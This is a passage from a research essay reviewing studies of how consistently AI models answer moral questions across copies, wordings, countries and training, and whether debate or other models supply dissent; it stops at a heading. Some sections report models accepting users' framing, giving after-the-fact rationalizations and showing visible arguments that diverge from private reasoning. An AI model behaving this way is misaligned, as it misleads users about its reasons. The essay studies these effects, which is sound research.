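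That conclusion is too strong, because a stage describes the kind of consideration someone appeals to, not their argument. In one of the six dilemmas, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug to save his dying wife, and the question is whether he may steal it. One person might answer that he may, because a life is worth more than property, and another that he may not, because everyone's rights deserve equal respect. Both answers could count as stage 5 or 6, though their verdicts and arguments differ.

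Using a model to assign the stages makes this problem worse. A model that has learned to associate phrases such as "human dignity" with mature moral reasoning may give a high score to any answer that contains them. Kasat and colleagues checked whether three judge models agreed, but all three could have learned the same association. The high scores are good evidence that models discuss very different problems in a similar style, but little evidence about whether a thousand sessions would defend debtors' prisons with the same argument.

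The most relevant finding for step 4 is that some models argued in the language of stages 5 and 6 but chose actions that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained to reason at length before answering. Such a mismatch would give a listener a contradiction to notice within a single answer, so it counts against the claim that a model's justification is coherent. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because people at any stage might steal the drug or refuse to, which makes it unclear how an action can belong to a stage.

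### How similar the wording is

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to answer 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, 50 times each. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, then scored how similar pairs of lists were. Two answers by the same model to the same prompt scored 0.857 on average, compared with 0.750 for answers by two different models and 0.657 for answers by two different people.

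The table shows these scores beside the results from Machidon and colleagues' study. Each row uses its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| What was compared | Copies of one model | Different models | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on short moral scenarios | Not measured | 0.912 | 0.881 |
| Principles cited for calling an action wrong | Not measured | 0.687 | 0.420 |
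| Text of answers to general prompts | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.657 |

The prompts in the language study were ordinary chatbot requests, not moral questions, and the study had only about three human answers per prompt. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which could have made them look more alike. But the gap in similarity remained when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters.

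The "hivemind" in the title comes from a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, who argued that models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that this description was wrong. They asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time and had a model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. There were also many rarer comparisons, such as a train, a glacier and a candle. In a set of answers Jiang's team had collected, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

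Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarity of answers to the same prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to one question will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with. People might have favoured the river too, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

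Some of the evidence still holds. In the original data, 61.2% of pairs of answers by the same model had a similarity score above 0.8, still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the high similarity between answers by the same model, averaging 0.805, and do not dispute that one metaphor dominated.

The later language study partly supplies the missing human baseline. Both papers used the same software to score similarity, so their results can be roughly compared. Model answers that express different ideas score about 0.7, higher than the 0.657 for answers by different people. This suggests that some of the similarity between model answers is in style, though the two studies used different prompts.

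### Rewording the question

The copies discussed so far mostly answered identical prompts, but real users describe the same situation in different ways. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore rewrote their Reddit dilemmas without changing the central conflict. Minor edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than changed when the same prompt was repeated. Persuasive cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", changed 10.8%. Retelling the story from a different point of view, or in the first person without the forum's slang, changed 24.3%.

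In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her very anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Claude now called him "paternalistic". It gave a fluent reason for the opposite verdict, much as the Swedish participants did when they defended opinions they had never marked.

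The format of the question affected the verdict as much as the story did. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Leaving out the instructions, so that the model responded only to the story, changed 55%. Some of that 55% may be error, because the verdict then had to be inferred from friendly advice, and two human annotators agreed on the implied verdict only 66% of the time.

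Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models' explanations are rationalizations that follow the verdict. Their main evidence is that the explanations' tone and vocabulary changed with the format. This is consistent with rationalization in the broad sense, but an honest reasoner who changed her mind would also change her explanation, so the result can't show what caused the verdicts.

Himmelreich found an even larger effect of wording. When he only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time, compared with 100% when he described the scenario in full. Most of the difference came from refusals and evasive answers, which made up 69% of its responses to the shorter prompt. The rest were divided about equally between yes and no, so copies given identical prompts did contradict each other. The yes rate for the shorter prompt had been 30% nine days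 earlier, and it may have fallen because OpenAI changed some of the software around the model.

A model can change its answer without contradicting itself. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. GPT-4o-mini said yes to "Should I push?" at most 7% of the time under any wording, but 92% of the time it said pushing him was morally permissible. These answers can be consistent, because someone can think an act is permissible without recommending it.

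These reversals could help expose an error. If a model blames a man in one session and clears him in another on the same facts, anyone who compares the sessions can see that at least one verdict is wrong. But reversals were most common where the model had no firm verdict. Rewriting the Reddit dilemmas changed 54% of the verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 8.9% of the verdicts that the other person was at fault. Many grave errors of the past did not seem like close calls to the people who made them. If a model were as sure about debtors' prisons as Thornwell was about slavery, rewording the question would probably change its verdict much less often than these averages suggest.

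### Countries, languages and tasks

A person's moral views depend heavily on where they grew up, so a model that adapted to each user's culture might reproduce some human variety. Pourdavood tested this by turning the 55 survey questions into requests for advice. One came from a father whose family wanted him to tell his gay son that homosexuality was wrong. Each request appeared once on its own and once for each of 12 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Egypt and Nigeria, with an opening sentence saying that the user was writing from that country.

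The advice hardly changed. In 75% of the comparisons, its position on the survey scale stayed the same, and the overall shift was not statistically significant for any country. When the position changed, it moved towards the country's actual views 60% of the time. Claude often softened its tone and acknowledged other perspectives, but it left the matter to the user's culture or values in only 3.5% of answers. Claude Sonnet 4 also coded the advice, so one copy of the model was grading the others' answers. A human coder checked 40 of the answers and never differed from it by more than one point.

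Removing the instruction to answer as a survey respondent had a larger effect, raising Claude's refusal rate on the survey questions from 14.9% to 44.4%. The answers it did give barely changed. A session that refuses to answer breaks the unanimity, but it doesn't dissent, because it gives no reason to doubt the usual verdict.

Changing a prompt's language has more effect than naming a country. In addition to the shifts in verdicts described earlier, *One Model, Many Morals* found that models' reasoning consistently contained less moral vocabulary when the prompt was in Hindi than when it was in English or Chinese. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that single models vary in the language of their justifications.

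A model's choices also depend on the task it is given. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Some choices were between countries, such as which has the more interesting culture. Others were between outcomes, and showed how many lives in one region a model treated as equal to one life in another. These exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between tasks, and much less when the prompt was paraphrased. The models' broad priorities stayed the same, but the order of outcomes within a category often changed.

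Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied the most of the five models in the country rankings, although its predecessor kept its positions when Pourdavood named different countries. A model writing a Reddit post may partly imitate the people who post there, whereas telling it that the user lives in Egypt gives it no reason to argue like an Egyptian. Copies may therefore disagree more when ghostwriting than when giving advice.

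### Which version of step 4 the evidence supports

The literal version of step 4 is false for the models in these studies. Copies of GPT-4o given identical prompts contradicted each other about the trolley problem, and some everyday dilemmas produced disagreement within three sessions. Good evidence supports a weaker version, that copies given similar prompts agree more than a crowd of people does, especially on questions where the model has a firm verdict.

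The evidence that copies of one model agree is strongest for verdicts. Claude gave the same answer all five times to most questions on which countries disagree. The evidence is good but less direct for the values that answers cite, because the main studies pooled or compared different models. The evidence on wording comes mostly from prompts unrelated to morality. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted metaphors by content, but none of these studies did the same for moral arguments from copies of one model. If moral arguments follow the same pattern as metaphors, a thousand defences of debtors' prisons from one model would contain one dominant argument, perhaps that lenders need reassurance, and some less common ones.

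Most of the models in these studies were also a year or more old by December 2026. Newer ones may be steadier, since *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that training a model with rewards for better moral arguments made its verdicts more stable.

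## How training can make moral arguments more consistent without making them more correct

A model could come to defend an error coherently, as assumed in step 5, without anyone intending it. Developers can teach a model arithmetic by rewarding correct sums, but there is no agreed list of correct moral verdicts. One alternative is to reward well-argued answers.

Suppose a model writes eight answers about debtors' prisons and all eight accept the prisons. A judge ranks the answers by how well they argue, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the best ones. The arguments improve, but the verdict stays the same because the judge had no rejection to reward. If the model rejected the prisons in 1% of its answers, about 8% of groups of eight would include a rejection, and a judge who preferred it would push the model towards changing its verdict. If the model rejected them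 once in 100,000 answers, only about one group in 12,500 would include one. So this kind of training has the fewest chances to correct the errors a model makes most consistently.

Learning to argue well might still improve verdicts indirectly, since weighing objections properly sometimes changes a conclusion. Marius De Kuthy Meurers, Aaron Parisi and Bernd Bohnet of Google DeepMind tested whether it does in *Consistency Is Not Validity*.

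### A model that judges its own arguments

The researchers took their dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A large model picked out 185 conflicts between two duties and translated each into logical formulas. To remove dilemmas with an easy compromise, a program kept only the 156 in which someone could fulfil either duty but not both. The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, to make 780 prompts. Each prompt specified which theory a much smaller model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, should argue from.

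The small model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared all 28 pairs of answers twice, once in each order. In each comparison, it assessed 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument deals with likely objections, before choosing the better answer overall. If its choice changed when the order did, the pair counted as a tie.

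Software turned the wins and ties into a score for each answer, with a deduction for being longer than the other seven. It then calculated how much better the answer had done than the rest:

advantage = the answer's score − the average score of the other seven answers

If an answer scored 1.0 and the others averaged 0.2, its advantage was 0.8, and training made the model more likely to write similar answers. A negative advantage made similar answers less likely. The calculation did not specify which duty should take priority.

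The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that people had already rated for quality, showing it each pair in both orders. It chose the same argument both times for about two thirds of the pairs, and in those cases its choice matched the human ratings 78.5% of the time. Where people's preference was strongest, its choice matched 93.3% of the time.

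### What the training changed

Between the model's first and second passes through the dilemmas, its answers began to sound more certain. They used "must" and "should" more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. This happened under all five ethical theories, so the model was learning a style of writing rather than the content of any one theory.

The researchers then tested the model on material it had not trained on. One test reversed the order of the options in 680 ambiguous dilemmas. Another used 1,391 posts seeking advice about everyday conflicts, each paired with a version told from the other side, to see whether the model sided with whoever was telling the story. In a third, the model had to choose the moral of a fable from five options.

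| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options were reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The steadier verdicts were an improvement. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had found models so sensitive to presentation that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change their answers. But the trained model was almost as likely as before to side with both parties to a quarrel, and it did slightly worse on the fables.

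The figures for accepting the user's framing are less certain because the model graded its own answers. When a larger model graded the same answers, the rate was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The two graders applied different standards, but both found an increase.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use the easiest premise available, which is usually the one the user supplied. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but it fits their results when they left the original model untrained and put four randomly chosen example answers in its prompt. Reordering then changed only 4.3% of its verdicts, fewer than after training, but by its own grading the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of the posts.

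Someone who tested the trained model only by reordering options would therefore think its moral judgment had improved. The researchers warn that consistency checks would hide the risk and that the same method could produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict chosen in advance. They decided not to release the trained models.

However, one of their measurements goes against step 4. Training made the model's verdicts steadier, but it didn't make every copy give the same argument. By the second pass, the model's eight answers to the same prompt had become 10% to 12% less similar to one another.

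The experiment used one small model and one way of building the reward. The researchers trained each version only once, although two variants of the method both improved consistency without improving judgment. No people rated the trained model's arguments. The three tests are also imperfect measures of moral judgment. For example, choosing the moral of a fable partly tests reading comprehension. The researchers did not test whether training made the model's defence of a known moral error more coherent. The results show that consistency can improve without correctness improving, but not how often this happens in the much larger models that people use.

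They also don't show that models generally reason badly about morality. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) revisits the most substantial evaluation so far and argues that recent papers have overstated the models' failings.

Developers could instead reward a model for its verdicts. *MoralReason* (2025) aims to teach a model the principles behind correct responses through reinforcement learning (training by reward), so that the model can apply them to new situations. But somebody has to decide which responses are correct, and if Thornwell had decided, the model would have learned to defend slavery.

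### Reasons given before and after a decision

Improving an argument is unlikely to improve a verdict that doesn't depend on it. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this dependence by changing when models gave their reasons. They used 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The models either reasoned step by step before deciding or decided first and explained afterwards. A separate model sorted the reasons into 16 types, half about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and half about rules or fairness, such as treating everyone equally.

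Models that decided first appealed to outcomes more often than models that reasoned first, but they saved the larger group less often. About 62% of the reasons given after a decision concerned outcomes, compared with about 53% of those given before. When the groups differed in size, models that decided first averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), while models that reasoned first averaged 0.79.

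Samway and colleagues also compared how often each model gave a type of reason with how often it saved the larger group. The correlations were generally much stronger when the models gave their reasons before choosing than when they gave them afterwards. The researchers suggest that explanations written afterwards may serve to satisfy people who expect one. But they say they can't establish causation, and correlations across models don't show what produced any single answer. Reasoning first may also have changed the decisions, so the reasons given beforehand don't necessarily describe how a model decides when it answers immediately.

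A user who asks for a verdict and then asks "why?" gets an explanation written after the verdict. Even a model that reasons before answering may show the user little of that reasoning. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the reward acted directly on the visible answer but not on the private reasoning before it, and the overlap in wording between the two fell by 35% during training. Different words can express the same reasons, but the drop makes the visible argument a less certain guide to the private reasoning. Similarly, Kasat and colleagues found that some models' choices don't fit their stated moral reasoning.

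### How people rate AI moral explanations

People often rate AI moral explanations above human ones. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best from a class of 68 philosophy undergraduates. Before learning that a computer had written any of the passages, participants rated GPT-4's as more intelligent, trustworthy and fair, and agreed with them more, but did not rate them as more compassionate.

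The effect size was r = 0.64, which is large by the usual conventions, but it mostly reflects how consistently participants favored GPT-4. The typical preference was modest, with a median overall score of −1.4 on a scale from −10 (preferring GPT-4 every time) to +10 (preferring the student every time). GPT-4's passages were about 25% longer on average. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the ratings to style.

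Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with someone more expert than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but no more nuanced. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* quotes another researcher, Maier, who calls the advantage slight.

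In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) reduced the influence of style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Their 187 raters included MBA students and a small panel of academics and clergy. When raters saw one piece of advice at a time, they scored GPT-4's only 0.11 points higher than Appiah's for usefulness on a seven-point scale (d = 0.08), a difference that chance could easily explain. When they compared the two directly, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Ordinary participants showed the clearest preference, choosing it 59.6% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

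Knowing the source changes these preferences. In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues asked one group whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI, and 72.6% preferred the human. Another group read both pieces of advice with their sources labelled, and 53.2% preferred the human's. Without labels, 46.3% did.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found a similar reluctance, with participants agreeing less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who wrote them. On the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, participants agreed more with answers that an AI had actually written than with human ones (d = 0.49). But the measure of agreement combined the verdict with the justification, and the newer of the two models was less willing than people to endorse such sacrifices. The higher agreement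 may therefore reflect its verdicts more than its arguments.

### Whether readers notice a wrong argument

High ratings don't show that readers can tell when a moral argument is wrong. In Aharoni and colleagues' published examples, the student and GPT-4 both condemn an armed robbery, so a rater could only judge which of them better explained why it was wrong. A rater who shares an error may also give high marks to a good defence of it, as many readers in Charleston would have given Thornwell's defence of slavery.

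Some errors can be detected only by comparing answers to several questions. Maier and colleagues found two such errors. Models were more biased than people towards doing nothing, and they had a yes–no bias that people lacked. Maier told PsyPost that high ratings do not mean the advice "is actually more sound".

To measure whether people notice errors, researchers have to include some answers they know are wrong. They have done this mainly for non-moral questions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people received AI predictions with or without explanations. Those who saw only the predictions relied more on the accurate ones than the inaccurate ones. Adding explanations raised reliance on the inaccurate predictions at least as much as on the accurate ones, so people followed the AI more often without making better decisions.

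*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that AI arguments for or against an answer to a commonsense question shifted people's ratings of how plausible the answer was, even though people have plenty of experience with such questions. If a model can make either side seem more plausible, its arguments are a poor guide to which side is right.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares AI and human persuaders. People judged the AI more persuasive and reliable, but arguing for the truth helped human persuaders most clearly. The AI's messages were about four times as long, which may account for some of the difference.

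A coherent argument can also make errors easier to find, because it states its premises clearly enough to check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people got the question right 27.5% of the time. With an explanation, they got it right 47.5% of the time, still less than half. Explanations also raised agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%.

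An LSAT question usually contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, whereas a defence of debtors' prisons depends on facts about lending and on how much a debtor's freedom matters. Critics could test the factual part by checking whether the poor could still borrow in countries that closed their debtors' prisons. If so, the model's argument would fail.

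## Whether copies of a model, or different models, can supply dissent

If every copy of a model accepts debtors' prisons, its developers or users could still try to get an objection by letting several copies discuss the question, telling one copy to disagree, or asking a model from another company. An objection is most useful to an observer if it comes from a source that doesn't share the model's errors, and some of these methods only appear to provide such a source.

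### Copies in discussion

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, compared the moral verdicts that copies of a model reach alone and together. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, in groups of two or three copies. Each group discussed a dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment. Each copy then wrote a private reflection. The copies rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 7.

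In personal dilemmas, someone must directly harm one person to help several others, for example by pushing a man to his death. Groups rated this as more acceptable than single copies did. The odds of a rating above any given point on the acceptability scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups (a shift of 0.594 on the logit scale). In impersonal dilemmas, such as pulling a lever, the ratings did not change significantly. All six models shifted in the same direction, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

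The result shows copies shifting together, and someone who tested only single sessions would misjudge what a group of the same copies would accept. The shift is not itself a moral error, and utilitarians might call it an improvement. Human groups shift the same way, apparently because discussion makes them more sensitive to consequences, whereas the models gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

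Those copies all started from the model's own opinion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, instead assigned copies opposing views on whether the narrator was in the wrong in 710 Reddit dilemmas that had divided human judges. Each copy also received only some of the facts. Over three rounds of discussion, the copies' positions converged. The final majority matched the verdict that the same model gave when asked directly in 66% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on which copies could read each other's messages. Random verdicts would match half the time, so the model's own opinion seems to have pulled the groups back towards it without fully deciding the outcome.

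The groups also lost information. By the third round, between 22% and 65% of the facts that mattered most to a dilemma no longer appeared in any copy's answer. Any summary leaves things out, but some of these losses probably did harm. On a separate set of clear-cut dilemmas that a single copy had judged correctly when given all the facts, groups gave the wrong verdict 19.2% of the time. Telling the copies to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to preserve the facts.

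A dissenting copy does not always give in. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) ran something like Asch's conformity experiment with four copies of one model. One copy judged a dilemma, the other three argued for assigned positions, and the first copy judged again. Across 78 dilemmas, the five more capable models tended to keep their verdict when one copy argued for it and two argued against it. Three of the five were more confident then than when all three copies argued for it. When all three argued against it, the more capable models gave up their first verdict in 41.5% of trials, and two weaker models did so in 91.5%.

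The researchers had to supply the disagreement, though. In a group of copies that all accept debtors' prisons, the same firmness would protect that view from an outside critic. Wang and Koch also found that when an argument supported a position one or two points from the models' own on a seven-point scale, the models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it, but they moved only 7% to 24% of the way when the position was at least four points away. A critic who wants to close the prisons could therefore expect to move the copies a smaller share of the way towards that position than a critic who wants shorter sentences could move them towards theirs.

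Researchers can also make a copy dissent by falsely telling it that it has already taken the opposing position. When a prompt described a position as GPT-4o's own previous answer, the model favoured it over its real first choice in 91% of trials, compared with 17% when the prompt attributed the position to another AI. GPT-5.4, a newer model, accepted the false memory in 12% of trials. Once the researchers argued for the original verdict, both models returned to it about three quarters of the time. This dissent is easy to undo, and it comes from a false statement in the prompt rather than from any feature of the dilemma.

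Some copies that give in to a majority may retain traces of their first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes factual debates in which researchers decoded the internal activity of copies that had abandoned their answers to join a majority. In three of the four models, these copies still represented the premise behind their original answer. The paper calls this dissent in a narrow sense and does not claim that the copies still believe the premise. Developers who can inspect a model's internal activity might use such traces, but ordinary users see only the agreement. The method can't reveal dissent if no copy disagreed at first.

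### Debates with known answers

We can more easily tell whether discussion helps when a question has a known answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave hard arithmetic and science problems to teams of ten copies. The copies answered separately, then revised their answers after reading each other's reasoning. In some tests, they adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time.

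The teams often contained a correct dissenter and outvoted it. In the worst case, the share of problems that at least one copy had solved was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share that the final vote got right. Copies that reviewed only their own work were at least as accurate as the teams and processed less than half as much text. The three models in the study were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights each, and Wang and Koch's results suggest that stronger models would conform less.

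*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) used a much more capable model, GPT-5.5 Chat, to decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Three copies had different roles. A skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate looked for support, and a domain expert checked details such as names and quantities. Each copy gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and gave a verdict again. Most of the second-round arguments added little to those from the first round.

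Ji then tried seven alternative sets of instructions for the three roles. Of 120 test items, 49 came out wrong under the original instructions and all seven alternatives. If seven prompts had each failed on a random half of the items, all seven would have failed on only about one item in 120. Many of the copies' mistakes stayed the same even though the roles changed what the copies looked for.

Neither study tested moral questions. A team of copies might be more likely to keep disagreeing about debtors' prisons than about arithmetic, since several answers to a moral question can seem reasonable. But the person reading their debate would have no answer key, so a correct dissenter would be harder to recognise.

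### Devil's advocates

Ji's skeptic resembles a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against a proposal whatever they think of it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people separated by partitions used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. They all favoured a low amount. Each person saw scripted messages instead of the others' real ones, and in some groups one of the supposed members argued for a high amount. Some participants believed that this was the member's real opinion, while others read the same arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked for them.

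Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their own position, although the technique is meant to make people question it.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested three kinds of devil's advocate with a management problem. Participants either didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, knew that she disagreed with her own arguments, or knew that she believed them. None of the three led participants to suggest more or better solutions. A sincere dissenter did, although she used the same script as the devil's advocate who believed her arguments. Nemeth thinks people respond differently to someone who is playing a part, partly because they have no hope of changing that person's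 mind.

Devil's advocacy helped in a later experiment by Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, in which groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Groups became less inclined to persist with a losing choice if their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. Copies of a model that share a verdict would lack that initial disagreement.

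An AI could avoid some of the difficulties people have in playing devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that human devil's advocates often argue weakly for views they don't hold, and that colleagues may dislike them for constantly objecting. It also cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved a team's predictions of risk under some conditions.

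Nemeth's experiments measured how people thought, not whether they discovered an error. A copy told to argue against debtors' prisons might raise a true and decisive objection, and the objection would be no weaker for being insincere. But readers who know the copy was told to object may spend their effort defending what they already believe. The copy may also miss the same objections as the model's other copies, as Ji's skeptic seems to have done.

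### Personas and human value profiles

Developers can also ask a copy of a model to answer as a particular kind of person and see whether its verdict changes. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models judged moral dilemmas while playing people of different ages, genders, nationalities and political views. Conservative personas appealed more to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones to care and fairness. With GPT-4o, authoritarian right-wing personas gave the harshest judgments, and libertarian left-wing personas were more lenient.

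The personas changed how much blame GPT-4o assigned, but every persona still leaned, on average, towards blaming the person who had described the dilemma. All but one of the models in the study blamed that person more than human judges did. Someone who compared the personas only with each other would have seen them disagree but missed the error they shared.

Russo and colleagues also tried personas in their study of Reddit dilemmas. Models given a commenter's likely age and gender came no closer to people's verdicts than the GPT models did without a persona. Giving models a profile of moral values worked better. For each topic, the researchers estimated how often people cited each of the study's 60 values, then drew profiles at random in roughly those proportions. A profile might contain three values, each with a weight. The model had to judge the dilemma by the values in its profile, so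 honesty might carry the most weight in one session and harmony in another.

With this method, the share of model judgments that found the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best of the other methods. Value diversity, measured by entropy, rose by 13.1%, from 0.46 to 0.52, which closed about half the gap with people. The method also worked on 300 new dilemmas, though less well, reducing the gap in verdicts from 24 points to 11 and raising entropy from 0.47 to 0.50.

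Russo and colleagues note that a model could keep its verdict and justify it with the values in its profile. The verdicts moved much closer to the human split, so this can't have happened every time. But the profiles reproduce a variety of values that people already hold. They can make copies disagree about Reddit dilemmas because Reddit users disagree. If a developer had drawn profiles from the published defenders of slavery, the copies could have given varied reasons and still all accepted slavery.

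### Errors that different companies' models share

A model from another company has different weights, so it might avoid the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

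Some of this agreement would arise even between models with nothing in common, because question writers include tempting wrong answers. But the pattern suggests that choosing a model from a different company does little to avoid shared errors. After allowing for other similarities, such as accuracy, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by only 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

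Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Many of them may have been unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected would have had trouble finding another that accepted them.

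Even when most models choose a wrong answer, another model may still give the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. On about one question in seven, the vote was wrong although at least one model was right, so someone who saw only the winning answer would have missed the correct one.

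Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, whereas Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. By the formula for the effective number of judges, three models with an average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

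These correlations probably overstate how much the models influence or resemble each other. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters each say 70% and the event doesn't happen, both have an error of +0.7, even if they reasoned separately and sensibly. Spiro also took the human figures from earlier research, which may have measured errors on other kinds of questions.

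Mixing models can still help. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three copies of Llama 3.1 discuss hard maths problems. When copies changed their answers after the first round, 89% of the changes ended in a wrong answer. When the researchers replaced one copy with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the share fell to 35%. The replacement was newer and larger, so some of the improvement may have come from its ability rather than its independence.

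Other tests found smaller gains or none. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of work on AI-written software, cites a study in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues had one model audit the evidence that others had proposed for or against a claim. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the verdicts more accurate, or more independent of the verdicts a single model reached alone.

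### Moral disagreement between companies' models

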